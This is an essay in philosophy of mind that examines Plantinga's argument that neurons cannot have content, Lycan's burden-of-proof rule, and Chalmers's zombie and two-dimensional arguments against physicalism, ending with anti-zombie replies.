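Plantinga thinks that nothing physical could have original content. However precisely we measure the connections between neurons and their rates of firing, he says, we will find no hint that they are about anything. He does not know how the retina turns light into electrical signals, but he has no doubt that it does. He thinks the case of neurons and beliefs is different, and compares the idea that a neural event has content to the idea that the number seven weighs five pounds. We can see that this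 is impossible, rather than just failing to understand how it could be true, because a number is not the sort of thing that weighs anything.

### Seeing an impossibility and failing to see a possibility

Premise 4 therefore depends on a distinction between seeing that something is impossible and failing to see how it is possible. If Plantinga has only failed to see how neurons could have contents, he has given little reason to think they could not. He recognises that people could confuse the two, but says that this "seems less likely" than mistaking a failure to see that something is impossible for seeing that it is possible.

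The history of gravity suggests that the confusion is common. Duncan notes that just before Leibniz argued in the *New Essays* that matter cannot naturally think, he argued in the same way that matter cannot naturally attract other matter at a distance. Leibniz said it was impossible to conceive how this could happen mechanically, so it did not happen without a miracle. Newton's theory of gravity nevertheless proved extremely successful.

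Locke had made a similar mistake when he wrote in the *Essay* that bodies affect each other only by pushing. After reading Newton, he decided that it was "too bold a presumption" to limit God's power by his own narrow conceptions, and promised to correct the passage in the next edition. But he added that he still could not conceive of any other way for bodies to act, so he kept the intuition even after learning that it was wrong.

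In Einstein's theory, which replaced Newton's, matter curves space and time, and changes in gravity travel no faster than light. So physicists have not simply shown that action at a distance is possible, and people who thought it absurd for the sun to pull instantly on the earth across empty space may have been partly right. But Leibniz was wrong to think that the only alternative to a miracle was bodies pushing each other. When that one kind of explanation failed, he concluded that there was no natural explanation. Duncan points out that considering other physical forces might not make thought any easier to explain, so Leibniz could be wrong about gravity and right about the mind. Still, the example shows that it is hard to judge reliably that something has no explanation.

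Living things are another example. Locke observed that everyone took plants to be wholly material, though nobody could conceive how the known properties of matter made them grow. Biologists called vitalists later insisted that physics and chemistry could never account for life. We can now explain much of how plants grow and reproduce, and the explanation involves molecules, such as DNA, that nobody in Locke's time could have described. Without knowing enough chemistry, someone who looked inside a seed and found only matter might have wrongly thought that nothing in it could produce a tree.

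The number seven is different. We can explain why nobody expects to discover that it weighs five pounds. Something has weight only if gravity pulls on it, so it must have a mass and a location, and seven has neither. Once you understand what weight and numbers are, no further discovery could change your mind.

To tell which kind of case you are in, it helps more to ask whether you can say what rules the thing out than to ask how strong the intuition is. Strength is not enough, since Leibniz was confident about gravity. We can say what rules the thing out for the number seven. But when Plantinga explains why neurons cannot have contents, he mostly lists features of neurons and says that none of them suggests a content. That sounds more like failing to see a possibility. To say what rules contents out, he would need an account of what it takes to have one, and philosophers have not agreed on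 such an account.

This test is imperfect because explanations have to end somewhere. If somebody asks why a thing cannot be both solid and not solid, there may be nothing to say except that it obviously cannot. Plantinga could claim that the impossibility of neurons thinking is basic in the same way. But practically everyone who understands the claim about solidity accepts it, while many philosophers who understand the claim about neurons reject it. Plantinga grants that the claim about neurons is less obvious than the claim that a proposition cannot be red.

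Another of his comparisons shows how a theory can change what seems absurd. He says that neither an elephant nor a set whose only member is an elephant could be a proposition, but he acknowledges that David Lewis disagreed about the set. Lewis thought that a proposition is a set of possible worlds and that worlds are concrete things like our own universe. On this theory, if some world consists of nothing but an elephant, the set containing only that elephant is a proposition. The theory may well be false, but to reject Lewis's conclusion we have to consider whether he was right about what propositions are, not just repeat that a set containing an elephant is the wrong sort of thing. Likewise, if a physicalist has a theory of what beliefs are, we have to consider whether that theory is right before we reject the conclusion that a physical thing can have them.

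### Whether souls are any easier to understand

Peter van Inwagen is a physicalist about human beings, but he feels the force of Leibniz's example. In *Dualism And Materialism* (1995), he wrote that a material thing with sensations "seems to be an impossible idea" when we examine it carefully. He replies that dualism does not help, because it is just as mysterious how a non-physical thing could think. We notice the mystery more easily in the physical case because we can picture a physical thing's workings and see that what we picture is not thought. We have no comparable way to picture a soul.

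Locke had made the same point against Bishop Stillingfleet, asking whether he could conceive how his own soul, "or any substance", thinks. He also imagined God creating two completely inactive substances, one material and one immaterial, neither of which yet thinks. Locke asked why, if God can give the power of thought to the immaterial one, he cannot give it to the other. Calling a substance immaterial means only that it lacks solidity, and taking solidity away from something does not make it think.

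Plantinga answers that the problem does not depend on what we can picture. He cannot picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from a hundred-sided one, but he is not tempted to think that such a figure is impossible. He says that a physical thing could think only through the interaction of its parts, whereas a soul has no parts, so the question of how they produce its thoughts does not arise. On his view, a soul's thinking is basic in the way that an electron's negative charge is basic, and it is improper to ask how the soul does it.

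Plantinga denies that a brain's thinking could also be basic. Things with parts do what they do by means of those parts, he argues, so a brain that thought without involving its neurons would be magic. He also says that an immaterial thinker does not seem impossible, and that if it did, we would have a very quick argument against the existence of God.

Plantinga is right that explanations can stop at basic facts. But physicists have measured the charge of the electron, while nobody has independently found a thinking thing without parts. Even if the soul has no parts, it is unclear what makes one of its thoughts about Proust and another about Cleveland. Plantinga would say nothing further does. He may be right, but then dualism avoids the question he asks about neurons only by treating the answer as basic.

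He might object that the dualist does not have to explain this. If no physical thing can think and we do think, then something non-physical thinks, whether or not we understand how. The argument is valid and requires only that immaterial thinkers not be impossible too. But some people have found them impossible. The philosopher Damaris Masham wrote to Leibniz that she could not conceive how something could exist and be nowhere. Suppose someone who agrees with her also finds it impossible for matter to think. She knows that she thinks, so if every thinker must be either material or immaterial, at least one of her intuitions is wrong, and she cannot tell which from the intuitions alone. Van Inwagen's reply should therefore have more force for her than for Plantinga, who finds only thinking matter impossible.

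### Explaining how thoughts are about things

The most direct reply to premise 4 would be to explain how a physical state could have a content. Many physicalists have tried to do this by starting with indicators. An obvious problem is that beliefs can be false. A frog may snap at a small pellet as if it were a fly, but if the frog's brain state indicates whatever regularly causes that state, perhaps it indicates *flies or pellets*, and the frog has made no mistake. Fred Dretske proposed that an indicator can acquire the function of indicating something, for example when an animal learns to use it to control its movements. The indicator can then fail to perform this function, as a broken fuel gauge does, and so misrepresent how things are.

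Functionalists offer another explanation, which is that a state is a certain belief because of the role it plays, including what causes it and how it combines with desires to produce actions. Michael Tooley relied on functionalism in his reply to one of Plantinga's later arguments, and Plantinga responded in *Functionalism and Materialism* (2012) by rejecting functionalism.

If a theory of either kind is correct, it is not surprising that a visitor to Leibniz's mill would find no thoughts there. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so you could examine the damaged skin in perfect detail without finding what makes it a sunburn rather than a burn from a lamp. Similarly, if a belief is about Proust partly because of how it is connected to Proust, you would not expect to find its content by examining neurons alone. Lycan makes a similar point about his Trafalgar Square example. He thinks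 that what everyone who holds that belief has in common is at best a complicated set of relations to Frenchmen, assassinations and the square itself.

Plantinga could reply that the visitor can also look outside the mill. She would find the sun that caused the burn, but for the belief she would find only more causes and effects, and it is not obvious why these should amount to a belief either. So physicalists who say that content depends on relations need to say which relations, and show that these give people the beliefs they actually have.

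Lycan is a physicalist, but he thinks that they have not come close. He calls the current theories "feeble". They deal only with concepts closely tied to a thinker's physical surroundings, and they don't apply to attitudes whose function is something other than to represent the world correctly, or to any thought that is even partly metaphorical. Lycan thinks that intentionality is a much greater difficulty for physicalism than consciousness, which many philosophers consider the greatest. He says that if we could explain intentionality in physical terms, we could fairly easily explain consciousness in terms of intentionality. He believes that the failure of these theories is a stronger argument for dualism than any argument about the felt qualities of experience.

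Lycan's argument, unlike Plantinga's, depends on how badly attempts to explain content have gone, not on an intuition that they could never succeed, and it is open to a different kind of reply. If theories of content work for simple beliefs about nearby objects, as Lycan's complaint seems to allow, then neurons are not related to contents as the number seven is to weight. The theories would already explain some contents and need extending to others, whereas no theory explains how even small numbers could weigh something. Plantinga would deny that the theories work even for simple beliefs, and whether he is right depends on their details.

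### Other support for the claim

A proof that the idea of a thinking physical thing is contradictory would settle the question. Stillingfleet did not find such a proof, and Plantinga does not claim to have one. Without one, a dualist might appeal to the nature of thought, as Leibniz did when he defined perception as something that only a thing without parts can do. But she then needs a reason to accept that definition without assuming that brains cannot think.

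She might instead rely on a general principle about parts and wholes. According to *Locke's Composition Principle and the Argument for God's Immateriality*, Locke argued that God is not material by using the principle that a thinking being cannot consist of unthinking parts, and this principle also explains why he thought it highly probable that our souls are immaterial. Plantinga similarly reasons that if electrons and quarks cannot think, then physical relations among them will not make an atom, a cell, or a brain think.

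But wholes often have features that their parts lack. A pattern of dots can be symmetrical although no single dot is a symmetrical pattern, and water is liquid although no single molecule is. The dualist may answer that in these cases we can see how the parts produce the feature. We can, but people once could not see how the parts of a plant made it grow. If the principle applies only when we cannot see how the parts would produce the feature, it gives the dualist no support beyond the intuition she began with.

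Failed explanations can also be evidence, as Lycan thinks they are. They are weak evidence if brains are so complicated that we should not expect to have succeeded yet. But if careful theories kept failing for the same reason even as scientists learned much more about the brain, it would become less plausible that the theories were only missing details. Such failures would not show that a thinking physical thing is impossible, but a dualist does not need to show that. Physicalism is false if the physical facts about human beings do not necessitate their thoughts, even if some other physical thing could think.

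## Zombies and the presumption that what is not shown impossible is possible

Plantinga thinks that no physical thing could have beliefs, and physicalists are committed to saying that no physical duplicate of a person could lack experience. Both are claims that something is impossible. Some philosophers think that anyone who makes such a claim has to support it, and that until they do, we may assume the thing is possible. If they are right, a dualist can assume that zombies are possible until a physicalist shows that they are impossible.

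### Lycan's rule and the mile-high unicycle

Lycan stated the rule in *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003). Someone who says that a thing is impossible, when it is not obviously so, "owes us an argument". He applied this to free will and determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Philosophers often expect anyone who thinks we could be free in such a world to explain how, but Lycan thought that those who say we could not be free should argue first. Even philosophers who share his respect for common sense disagree about this. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) argues that they can plausibly leave the burden with those who think freedom and determinism are compatible.

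Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) explain in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* that the rule rests on a thing being possible if it happens in at least one possible world. A claim that something is impossible therefore covers every possible world, so it seems to need more support.

Chalmers had already used a similar rule for zombies. On page 96 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he asks how anyone would argue that a mile-high unicycle is logically possible. He answers that it just seems obvious, and that he could do little except repeat the description. He then says that "a certain burden of proof lies on those who claim" that a description is logically impossible. They have to indicate roughly where the contradiction is, and they can't create one by defining a unicycle as shorter than the Statue of Liberty. The possibility of zombies seems just as obvious to Chalmers, so he asks his opponents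 to find the contradiction in the idea of a physical duplicate without experience.

Chalmers asks for a contradiction, which is harder to provide than the argument Lycan asks for. The idea of water without hydrogen contains no contradiction, but chemists have given us an excellent argument that such water is impossible. Chalmers is aware of this, and in that chapter he uses "logically possible" to mean only that a description is coherent. He argues separately, in the next chapter, that zombies are metaphysically possible. So even if the unicycle rule is right, it creates a presumption only that the idea of a zombie makes sense.

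The reason for Lycan's rule is also weaker than it looks. Goldbach's unproved conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The conjecture covers infinitely many numbers, and a single exception would make it false, but this gives us no reason to expect an exception. Likewise, the claim that zombies exist in some possible world is not more likely to be true just because one such world would be enough.

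In *The Possibility Bias is not Justified*, Samuel Kimpton-Nye argues that philosophers have no good reason to be more suspicious of necessity than of possibility. Empiricists distrust necessity because nobody can observe it. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball roll away, but we do not see that it had to. Kimpton-Nye points out that we also do not see that it could have looped the loop. If we should distrust claims about what must happen because we cannot observe their truth, we should equally distrust claims about what could have happened but did not.

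A general presumption of possibility can even support incompatible claims. Suppose that a perfect being would exist in every possible world if it existed in any. Such a being is not obviously impossible. Neither is what van Inwagen calls a "knowno", someone who knows that there is no perfect being. But if a perfect being is possible, it exists in every world, so nobody in any world can know that it doesn't. Since at most one of the two is possible, they cannot each have a better than even chance of being possible. Zombies raise the same difficulty, because some physicalists say that anti-zombies, purely physical duplicates of us who are conscious, are also conceivable.

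This does not undermine Lycan's rule if the rule concerns only who has to argue for their claim in a debate. A theist who calls knownos impossible and an atheist who calls a perfect being impossible can both have to give an argument. But the rule cannot be a reason to *believe* that whatever nobody has ruled out is possible.

### What each side owes at each premise

The idea of a zombie is older than the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* quotes G. F. Stout, who in 1931 described a world in which human bodies went on building bridges, speaking in Parliament and arguing about materialism, though nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible, and used it to attack epiphenomenalism, which implies that experience makes no difference to what bodies do. In the 1970s, Keith Campbell and Robert Kirk turned similar cases against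 physicalism. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Physicalists rarely dispute premise 3. Kripke imagined God creating the physical universe and asked whether God would then have more work to do to create consciousness. A physicalist has to say no. Stephan Leuenberger has suggested that a physicalist could accept that zombies are possible in a world where something non-physical prevents brains from producing experience. But if an experience *is* a brain process, nothing could prevent the experience while leaving the brain process in place. A physicalist who accepts that zombies are possible therefore has to explain why the view still counts as physicalism.

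Premise 1 is the dualist's claim, so she has to support it if somebody questions it. This would be easy if the claim were about unicorns. Cottrell observes that we can check the idea of a unicorn by drawing a white horse with a horn on its forehead, and he agrees that anyone who still finds the idea incoherent should say why. He then considers a person who behaves perfectly normally but has only sawdust in his skull. We can picture the sawdust and the behaviour, but to conceive of such a person we must also conceive how sawdust could control what he says. This problem does not arise for a zombie, because its neurons control its behaviour just as ours do. But we cannot check the idea of a zombie by drawing one, because the drawing would look exactly like a drawing of a conscious person.

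Chalmers supports premise 1 with Block's story in which the people of China use radios to do the work of a brain's neurons. Chalmers suspects that such a system would be conscious, but he argues that someone who denies this is not contradicting themselves. He then replaces the people with silicon chips, and the chips with neurons, while keeping the organisation the same. He argues that if it is coherent to suppose that the first system feels nothing, it must be coherent to suppose the same of the last, because swapping one kind of part for another could not introduce a contradiction.

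A functionalist can reply that the first supposition is incoherent. If "conscious" *means* having states that play certain roles, then anything that duplicates those roles is conscious by definition. This would provide the contradiction Chalmers asks for. But the functionalist needs to show that the word means this, which most philosophers doubt.

Dennett's objection also relies on a broadly functionalist view. He thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies always underestimate the task and end up imagining something that does not fit their own definition. In his view, consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to handle information, so a creature with all of our abilities could not lack it. He therefore has to support this view before he can use it against zombies.

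Daniel Stoljar argues instead that we probably do not know all the relevant physical facts, so we cannot properly conceive of a complete physical duplicate. He can make this objection without claiming that zombies are impossible, so he does not have to find a contradiction in the idea of them.

Chalmers considers the similar objection that nobody can imagine billions of neurons. He replies that the details could matter only by giving the system more sophisticated abilities, which we can imagine directly. If a critic thinks the details matter in some other way, Chalmers says, "she owes us an account of what that way might be". But Chalmers is himself claiming that the details could not matter in any other way, and by Lycan's rule he owes an argument for that claim of impossibility unless it is obvious.

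### Grades of conceivability

Chalmers does offer such an argument, but it depends on the more exact account of conceivability he gives in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. A hypothesis is *negatively* conceivable if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. It is *positively* conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Each kind can hold either at first sight or ideally. A hypothesis is conceivable at first sight if a particular person, on first considering it, fails to rule it out or seems able to imagine it. It is ideally conceivable, which is the stronger condition, if it would still pass the test after unlimited reflection, including reflection on any details added to the imagined situation. For example, "there is a flying pig" is almost certainly conceivable in all of these senses, while "2 + 2 = 5" is conceivable in none of them.

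Nobody can yet rule out either Goldbach's conjecture or its denial, so both are negatively conceivable at first sight. But mathematical truths are necessary, so either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. This weakest kind of conceivability therefore does not guarantee possibility.

Imagining a scenario in more detail does not necessarily help. You can picture mathematicians announcing a false result, as with Yablo's hundred-digit number. Chalmers makes the same point on page 99 of *The Conscious Mind* about an announced counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which we know to be true.

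An ideal reasoner might do better. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the reasoner could find an exception by checking even numbers one after another. If it is true, the checking would never end, and any particular system of mathematics might lack a proof, since Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent system of the usual kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Chalmers replies that a truth can be unprovable in one system and still be knowable by reasoning, so he sees no good reason to think that the conjecture and its denial are both ideally conceivable. If there were a mathematical truth that even an ideal reasoner could not discover, its denial would be negatively conceivable in the ideal sense but impossible. Chalmers could then rely on positive conceivability instead, because nobody can clearly imagine a situation in which such a truth is false.

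So premise 2 can be true only if "conceivable" means ideally conceivable. But the dualist must then use the same sense in premise 1, and "I can see no contradiction" is no longer enough to support it. In the blog post *Zombies! Zombies?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to seeing no contradiction at first glance in the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis has since been proved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that a mathematician named Alpöge found a proof in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. For 167 years nobody had found a contradiction in denying the hypothesis, even though it could not have been false.

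Andrew Bailey objects that reasoners as limited as we are cannot know what is ideally conceivable. Chalmers answers that we sometimes can. We know that no amount of reflection would make "0 = 1" conceivable, and that none would rule out "someone exists". For zombies, he argues as follows:

1. Physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change.
2. Reasoning could take us from such a description to experience only if our concept of experience were also a concept of some structure or function.
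3. It is not.
4. So even an ideal reasoner could not rule out zombies.

This is better than merely failing to find a contradiction, because it gives a reason to think there is none. The weak point is premise 3. One reason to accept it is that a system could apparently perform every function of a brain and feel nothing, but this is very close to the intuition the argument is meant to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to Kirk's arguments from the 1970s. Chalmers also appeals to the case of Mary, who seems to learn something she could not have worked out. But a physicalist who doubts that we can judge what an ideal reasoner would know about zombies will have the same doubt about Mary.

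### Descartes's argument and Arnauld's triangle

Philosophers argued about the difference between failing to see a connection and seeing that there is none long before anyone wrote about zombies. In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes argued that he was distinct from his body:

1. I can clearly and distinctly understand myself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and my body as a thing that takes up space and does not think.
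2. If I can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could make them exist apart.
3. If two things could exist apart, they are distinct.
4. So I am distinct from my body.

The zombie argument starts with an imagined body that has no mind, the reverse of Descartes's thought experiment about a mind without a body. In both arguments, what we can conceive is supposed to show what is possible, which is then supposed to show what we are.

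Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian and philosopher, replied with an example from geometry. If you draw a triangle in a semicircle, with the diameter as one side and the opposite corner on the arc, the angle at that corner is always a right angle. Someone could be certain of this but doubt, or even deny, Pythagoras's theorem that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. By Descartes's reasoning, he could conclude that God could make a right-angled triangle for which the theorem was false, but not even God could do that. Perhaps Descartes, who was certain that he was a thinking thing, had similarly failed to notice that he was also a physical one.

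Descartes answered that the man can think about the triangle without thinking about the theorem, but cannot clearly understand the triangle while denying that the theorem is true of it. By contrast, Descartes claimed that he could understand his mind as a complete thing while denying that it had any bodily properties. In Chalmers's terms, the denial of Pythagoras's theorem is only negatively conceivable at first sight, while Descartes claimed to have a positive conception that would survive reflection.

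That would be a good answer if Descartes could show that his conception was of the second kind. The man who doubts Pythagoras's theorem might also say that he understands the triangle completely, and only the proof shows that he doesn't. A dualist can fairly reply that nobody has a comparable proof about the mind. But Arnauld's man had not seen a proof at first either, and that did not make his doubt a better guide to what God could do.

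Descartes's argument also assumes that my body could not exist as something non-physical. If it could, I might be my body even if I could exist in a world with nothing physical in it. In *A New Objection to A Priori Arguments for Dualism*, Trenton Merricks notes that Plantinga supports this assumption only by saying that the alternative seems impossible to him. It seems impossible to most other people too, but here the dualist is the one claiming that something is impossible. So if Lycan's rule applies to physicalists who reject zombies, it applies to Plantinga as well.

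### Why the explanation for heat seems to fail for pain

Many physicalists do not expect anyone to find a proof like the one for Pythagoras's theorem. They think the link between brain processes and experience, like the link between H₂O and water, is necessary but cannot be discovered by reasoning alone. On this view, zombies can be ideally conceivable and still impossible, so premise 2 is false.

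Kripke did more than anyone to persuade philosophers to accept a posteriori necessities. But he argued that physicalists must explain why pain and C-fibre stimulation seem separable, as physicists can explain why heat seems separable from the motion of molecules.

The physicist's explanation depends on the difference between heat and the sensation of heat. We first identify heat as whatever produces a certain sensation in us, but heat could have existed without producing it. Kripke says that God could create heat just by creating moving molecules, but had to do something more, such as giving people suitable nerves, to make them feel it as heat. So when we seem to imagine molecular motion without heat, we are imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, which is possible but is not molecular motion without heat.

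The physicalist cannot say the same about pain. We identify pain by how it feels, and pain could not exist without that feeling. If God created C-fibre stimulation and then had to do something more to make creatures feel it as pain, C-fibre stimulation is not pain.

Richard Boyd suggested that the mistake might be about the brain instead. We identify C-fibre stimulation by how it looks under a microscope or by its place in a theory, not by its essence. So perhaps someone who seems to imagine C-fibre stimulation without pain is imagining something else that looks like C-fibre stimulation. This explanation has the same form as the one for heat. But zombies are supposed to match us in every detail that physics describes, so any physical difference between them and us must be in something physics leaves out.

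Brian Loar accepted that the explanation for heat does not carry over to pain, and tried to show why physicalists do not need it. You might recognise a kind of cactus ("one of those again") without knowing any botany, and a botanist might know the same kind only under a scientific description. Reasoning alone could not tell either of you that you were thinking of the same kind of plant. Loar thought that we similarly recognise pain when we have it, and that our concept of pain and the scientific concept of some brain process might pick out a single property. If so, nobody could deduce from the scientific description that the property was pain, although it could not have existed without being pain.

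Chalmers objects that you recognise the cactus by how it looks to you, which is a different property from the one the botanist describes. This explains how the two concepts can refer to the same plant without anyone being able to work out that they do. Loar denied that there is any such intermediate property for pain, since we recognise pain by the painful feeling itself. The comparison with the cactus therefore can't explain how a concept of pain and a physical concept could refer to the same thing. Chalmers adds that in every other case where two independent concepts pick out their objects directly, without such a property, the objects are different.

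This would be a serious objection if Loar wanted to prove that pain is a brain process, but he needed only to show that the zombie argument does not refute physicalism. Other cases are limited evidence here because pain is unusual: we can think about it by having it. Chalmers would still be right that Loar has not explained how the two concepts come to pick out one property. Other physicalists, including Christopher Hill, offer psychological explanations of why zombies seem possible. Chalmers says these explanations too must show why we can conceive of something impossible, since there is also a psychological explanation of how we conceive of red squares, which are possible.

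### The two-dimensional argument

Chalmers's main reply to these physicalists is that water was never a counterexample to premise 2. Suppose that in some possible world the rivers contain a clear, drinkable liquid called XYZ, which is not H₂O. We can consider this world in two ways. If we treat it as a way things could have been, then, given that our own water is H₂O, XYZ merely resembles water, and "Water is not H₂O" is false of that world. But if we discovered that our *own* world was like that, with XYZ in our rivers and taps, we would conclude that water is not H₂O.

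This is why Chalmers calls his approach two-dimensional. A sentence is 1-possible if it is true of some possible world when we take that world to be our own. It is 2-possible if it is true of some possible world when we treat that world as an alternative to ours, which is ordinary metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H₂O" is 1-possible but not 2-possible. Chalmers thinks all of Kripke's examples have this structure, and that whatever is ideally conceivable is at least 1-possible.

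Let P be all the physical truths about our world and Q some truth about experience, such as that somebody is conscious. The zombie hypothesis is then P and not-Q, or $P \wedge \neg Q$. The full argument is:

1. $P \wedge \neg Q$ is ideally conceivable.
2. If $P \wedge \neg Q$ is ideally conceivable, it is 1-possible.
3. If $P \wedge \neg Q$ is 1-possible, then either it is 2-possible or Russellian monism is true.
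4. If $P \wedge \neg Q$ is 2-possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Premise 3 replaces Kripke's point about pain. With water, 1-possibility and 2-possibility differ because something can look like water without being water. Chalmers argues that nothing can feel like consciousness without being consciousness, so Q cannot create such a difference, but P might. Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever property makes things resist acceleration in our world, and a different property, "schmass", does so in the imagined world. Every equation of physics would hold there, but that world would not be a true physical duplicate of ours.

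In that case, zombies might be possible in a world of schmass and impossible in a world of mass. Consciousness would depend on what mass is in itself as well as what it does. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who held that physics describes the relations between things but not their inner nature. Boyd's suggestion also leads to this view, and Chalmers thinks Stoljar's appeal to unknown physical facts does too. Chalmers admits that Russellian monism is arguably a form of physicalism, though many physicalists would not want it. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not refute every view that someone might call physicalism.

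### Necessities with no further explanation

A physicalist who accepts premise 1 and rejects Russellian monism has to deny premise 2. She must say that no possible world makes the zombie hypothesis true, even if we treat that world as our own. Chalmers calls this a *strong necessity*. A theist would accept a similar necessity if she believed that God exists in every possible world but that no amount of reasoning could prove it. A world without God would then be ideally conceivable but impossible, and there would be no other possible world, like those of XYZ or schmass, that we had mistaken for a godless one.

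Chalmers thinks there are no strong necessities. He argues that Kripke's examples don't support them, that they would be brute facts, and that the only reason to believe in one about the mind is to save physicalism. He accepts that some laws of nature are brute facts too, but thinks they could have been different, unlike the link physicalists propose between the physical and the mental.

Some physicalists, including David Papineau, answer that an identity needs no explanation. Cicero was also called Tully. We can ask why people had two names for him and how historians know that Cicero was Tully, but not why Cicero *was* Tully. Likewise, if pain is a brain process, there is no question of why the two go together, because they are one thing. This seems right about identities, but it does not settle the dispute. Chalmers asks whether a true identity could leave its denial ideally conceivable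 without there being any world like the XYZ world. "Cicero is Tully" is not an example of this, because we can imagine discovering that the two names came down to us from different men.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker question whether consciousness is exceptional. They argue that even "water boils at 100 degrees" does not follow by reasoning alone from the truths of microphysics. If they are right, the same kind of gap exists for water, and nobody concludes that water is non-physical. Polger says that Chalmers would then lose one of his key arguments against physicalism. Chalmers and Jackson reply that an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts about water. Chalmers adds that nobody can positively conceive of a world that is physically just like ours but has no water. That seems a real difference between water and experience, but it shows only that zombies are easier to imagine than such a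 world.

Chalmers examines more than a dozen proposed counterexamples to his principle and finds none of them clear. For two of them, he partly relies on the principle itself, which he says gives us a reason to reject the theist's necessary God and the view that no world could have different fundamental laws. He has other objections to both, but someone who finds either view plausible will not agree that the principle has survived the test. A better reply available to him is that these necessities would not help physicalists. If God existed in every possible world, the physical facts could not hold without God, but that would not make God physical. A physicalist therefore needs more than a brute necessary link between the brain and experience. The experience must be nothing over and above the brain process, as it would be if they were identical.

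The claim that there are no strong necessities is also a claim about what is impossible, because Chalmers holds that his principle is necessarily true if it is true at all. Strong necessities are strange, but it is not obvious that there cannot be any. By Lycan's rule, the dualist therefore owes an argument at premise 2. Chalmers sketches one. We use the idea of possibility to make sense of what people think, what their words mean and how they reason, and he argues that only a notion tied to what reason can rule out would suit these purposes. A physicalist can agree that we need such a notion and still doubt that it settles what pain is, since chemists did not discover what water is by working out what an ideal reasoner could rule out.

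## The same reasoning used in favour of physicalism

If we may assume that zombies are possible until somebody shows otherwise, a physicalist may likewise assume that the physical facts could necessitate experience. She can say that nobody has found a contradiction in that idea either. But the two possibilities exclude each other, so we cannot presume both.

### Two possibilities that exclude each other

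As before, P is all the physical truths about our world and Q is some truth about experience. The dualist asks us to grant that P could have been true without Q, or $\Diamond(P \wedge \neg Q)$, where ◇ means "possibly". If we grant this, physicalism is false. The physicalist asks us to grant only that it *could* have been necessary that if P, then Q. This sounds modest, but she can then argue as follows:

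1. It is possible that it is necessary that if P, then Q: $\Diamond\Box(P \supset Q)$.
2. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary: $\Diamond\Box A \supset \Box A$.
3. So it is necessary that if P, then Q: $\Box(P \supset Q)$.
4. So P could not have been true without Q: $\neg\Diamond(P \wedge \neg Q)$.

By step 1, there is a possible world, w, in which "if P, then Q" is necessary, meaning that it is true in every world possible from the standpoint of w. Step 2 is the distinctive principle of S5, the usual logic of metaphysical possibility. In S5, the worlds possible from the standpoint of w are the same ones that are possible from ours. So "if P, then Q" is true in every world possible from ours, and none of those worlds contains zombies.

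S5 is plausible because it seems that whatever is possible would still have been possible if things had turned out differently. Nathan Salmon has questioned this with examples about what objects are made of. Suppose a statue could have been made with up to a tenth of its bronze different, but no more, and that each arm is a tenth of the statue. It could have had different bronze in its left arm or its right arm. But if it had been made with the different left arm, a statue with the original left arm and a different right arm would have differed from it by a fifth. So something that is in fact possible would not have been possible. Even if Salmon is right about statues, it is hard to see a similar reason to think that brain processes necessitate pain from the standpoint of one world but not another.

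VandenHombergh (2018), in *Consciousness, Conceivability, and Intrinsic Reduction*, discusses two earlier versions of this argument. Peter Marton concluded in 1998 that dualists have the burden of showing that physicalism is inconceivable. Scott Sturgeon concluded in 2000 that the reasoning on each side undercuts the reasoning on the other. Dualists can avoid the argument by denying the modal logic S5, but Marton replied that dualists need S5 too. VandenHombergh points out that they don't, because a single zombie world that is possible relative to our world is enough to refute physicalism.

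Chalmers also replies by questioning step 1. To conceive of a zombie, you need to conceive of only one world, but to conceive of a necessity, you need to conceive of how all possible worlds are. Perhaps conceivability is a good guide to possibility only in the first case.

### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*, avoids this reply by describing a single world. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person, with exactly the same experiences but no non-physical properties, living in a world that duplicates ours physically and contains nothing else. The argument copies the one about zombies:

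1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If anti-zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

Chalmers describes his zombie twin as physically identical to him, except that "all is dark inside". Frankish describes a twin who is physically identical to him and has nothing non-physical added, but is still conscious. Neither description contains an obvious contradiction. Premise 2 relies on the same principle that dualists apply to zombies. Premise 3 draws a conclusion about our world from a merely possible one, because if anti-zombies are conscious and nothing in their world is non-physical, then the physical facts there necessitate experience. Our world has the same physical facts, so they necessitate experience here too.

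Frankish's aim is to cancel the zombie argument; he does not think we can find out what consciousness is this easily. Both sides can agree that a world with everything physical in ours and nothing more is possible (a physicalist thinks it is our world), but they disagree about whether anyone in it is conscious. Since both answers cannot be right, zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If both are conceivable, then conceivability does not guarantee possibility. A dualist who wants to keep that guarantee has to say that anti-zombies are inconceivable, and under Chalmers's own rule about the unicycle, she then has the burden of indicating where the contradiction is.

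Richard Brown gave a similar argument in 2010 about "shombies", conscious physical duplicates of himself in a world without non-physical properties. A commenter on the blog post *The Problem of Zombie Minds* concludes that either shombies show that zombies are inconceivable, or any fault in the shombie argument is also a fault in the zombie argument.

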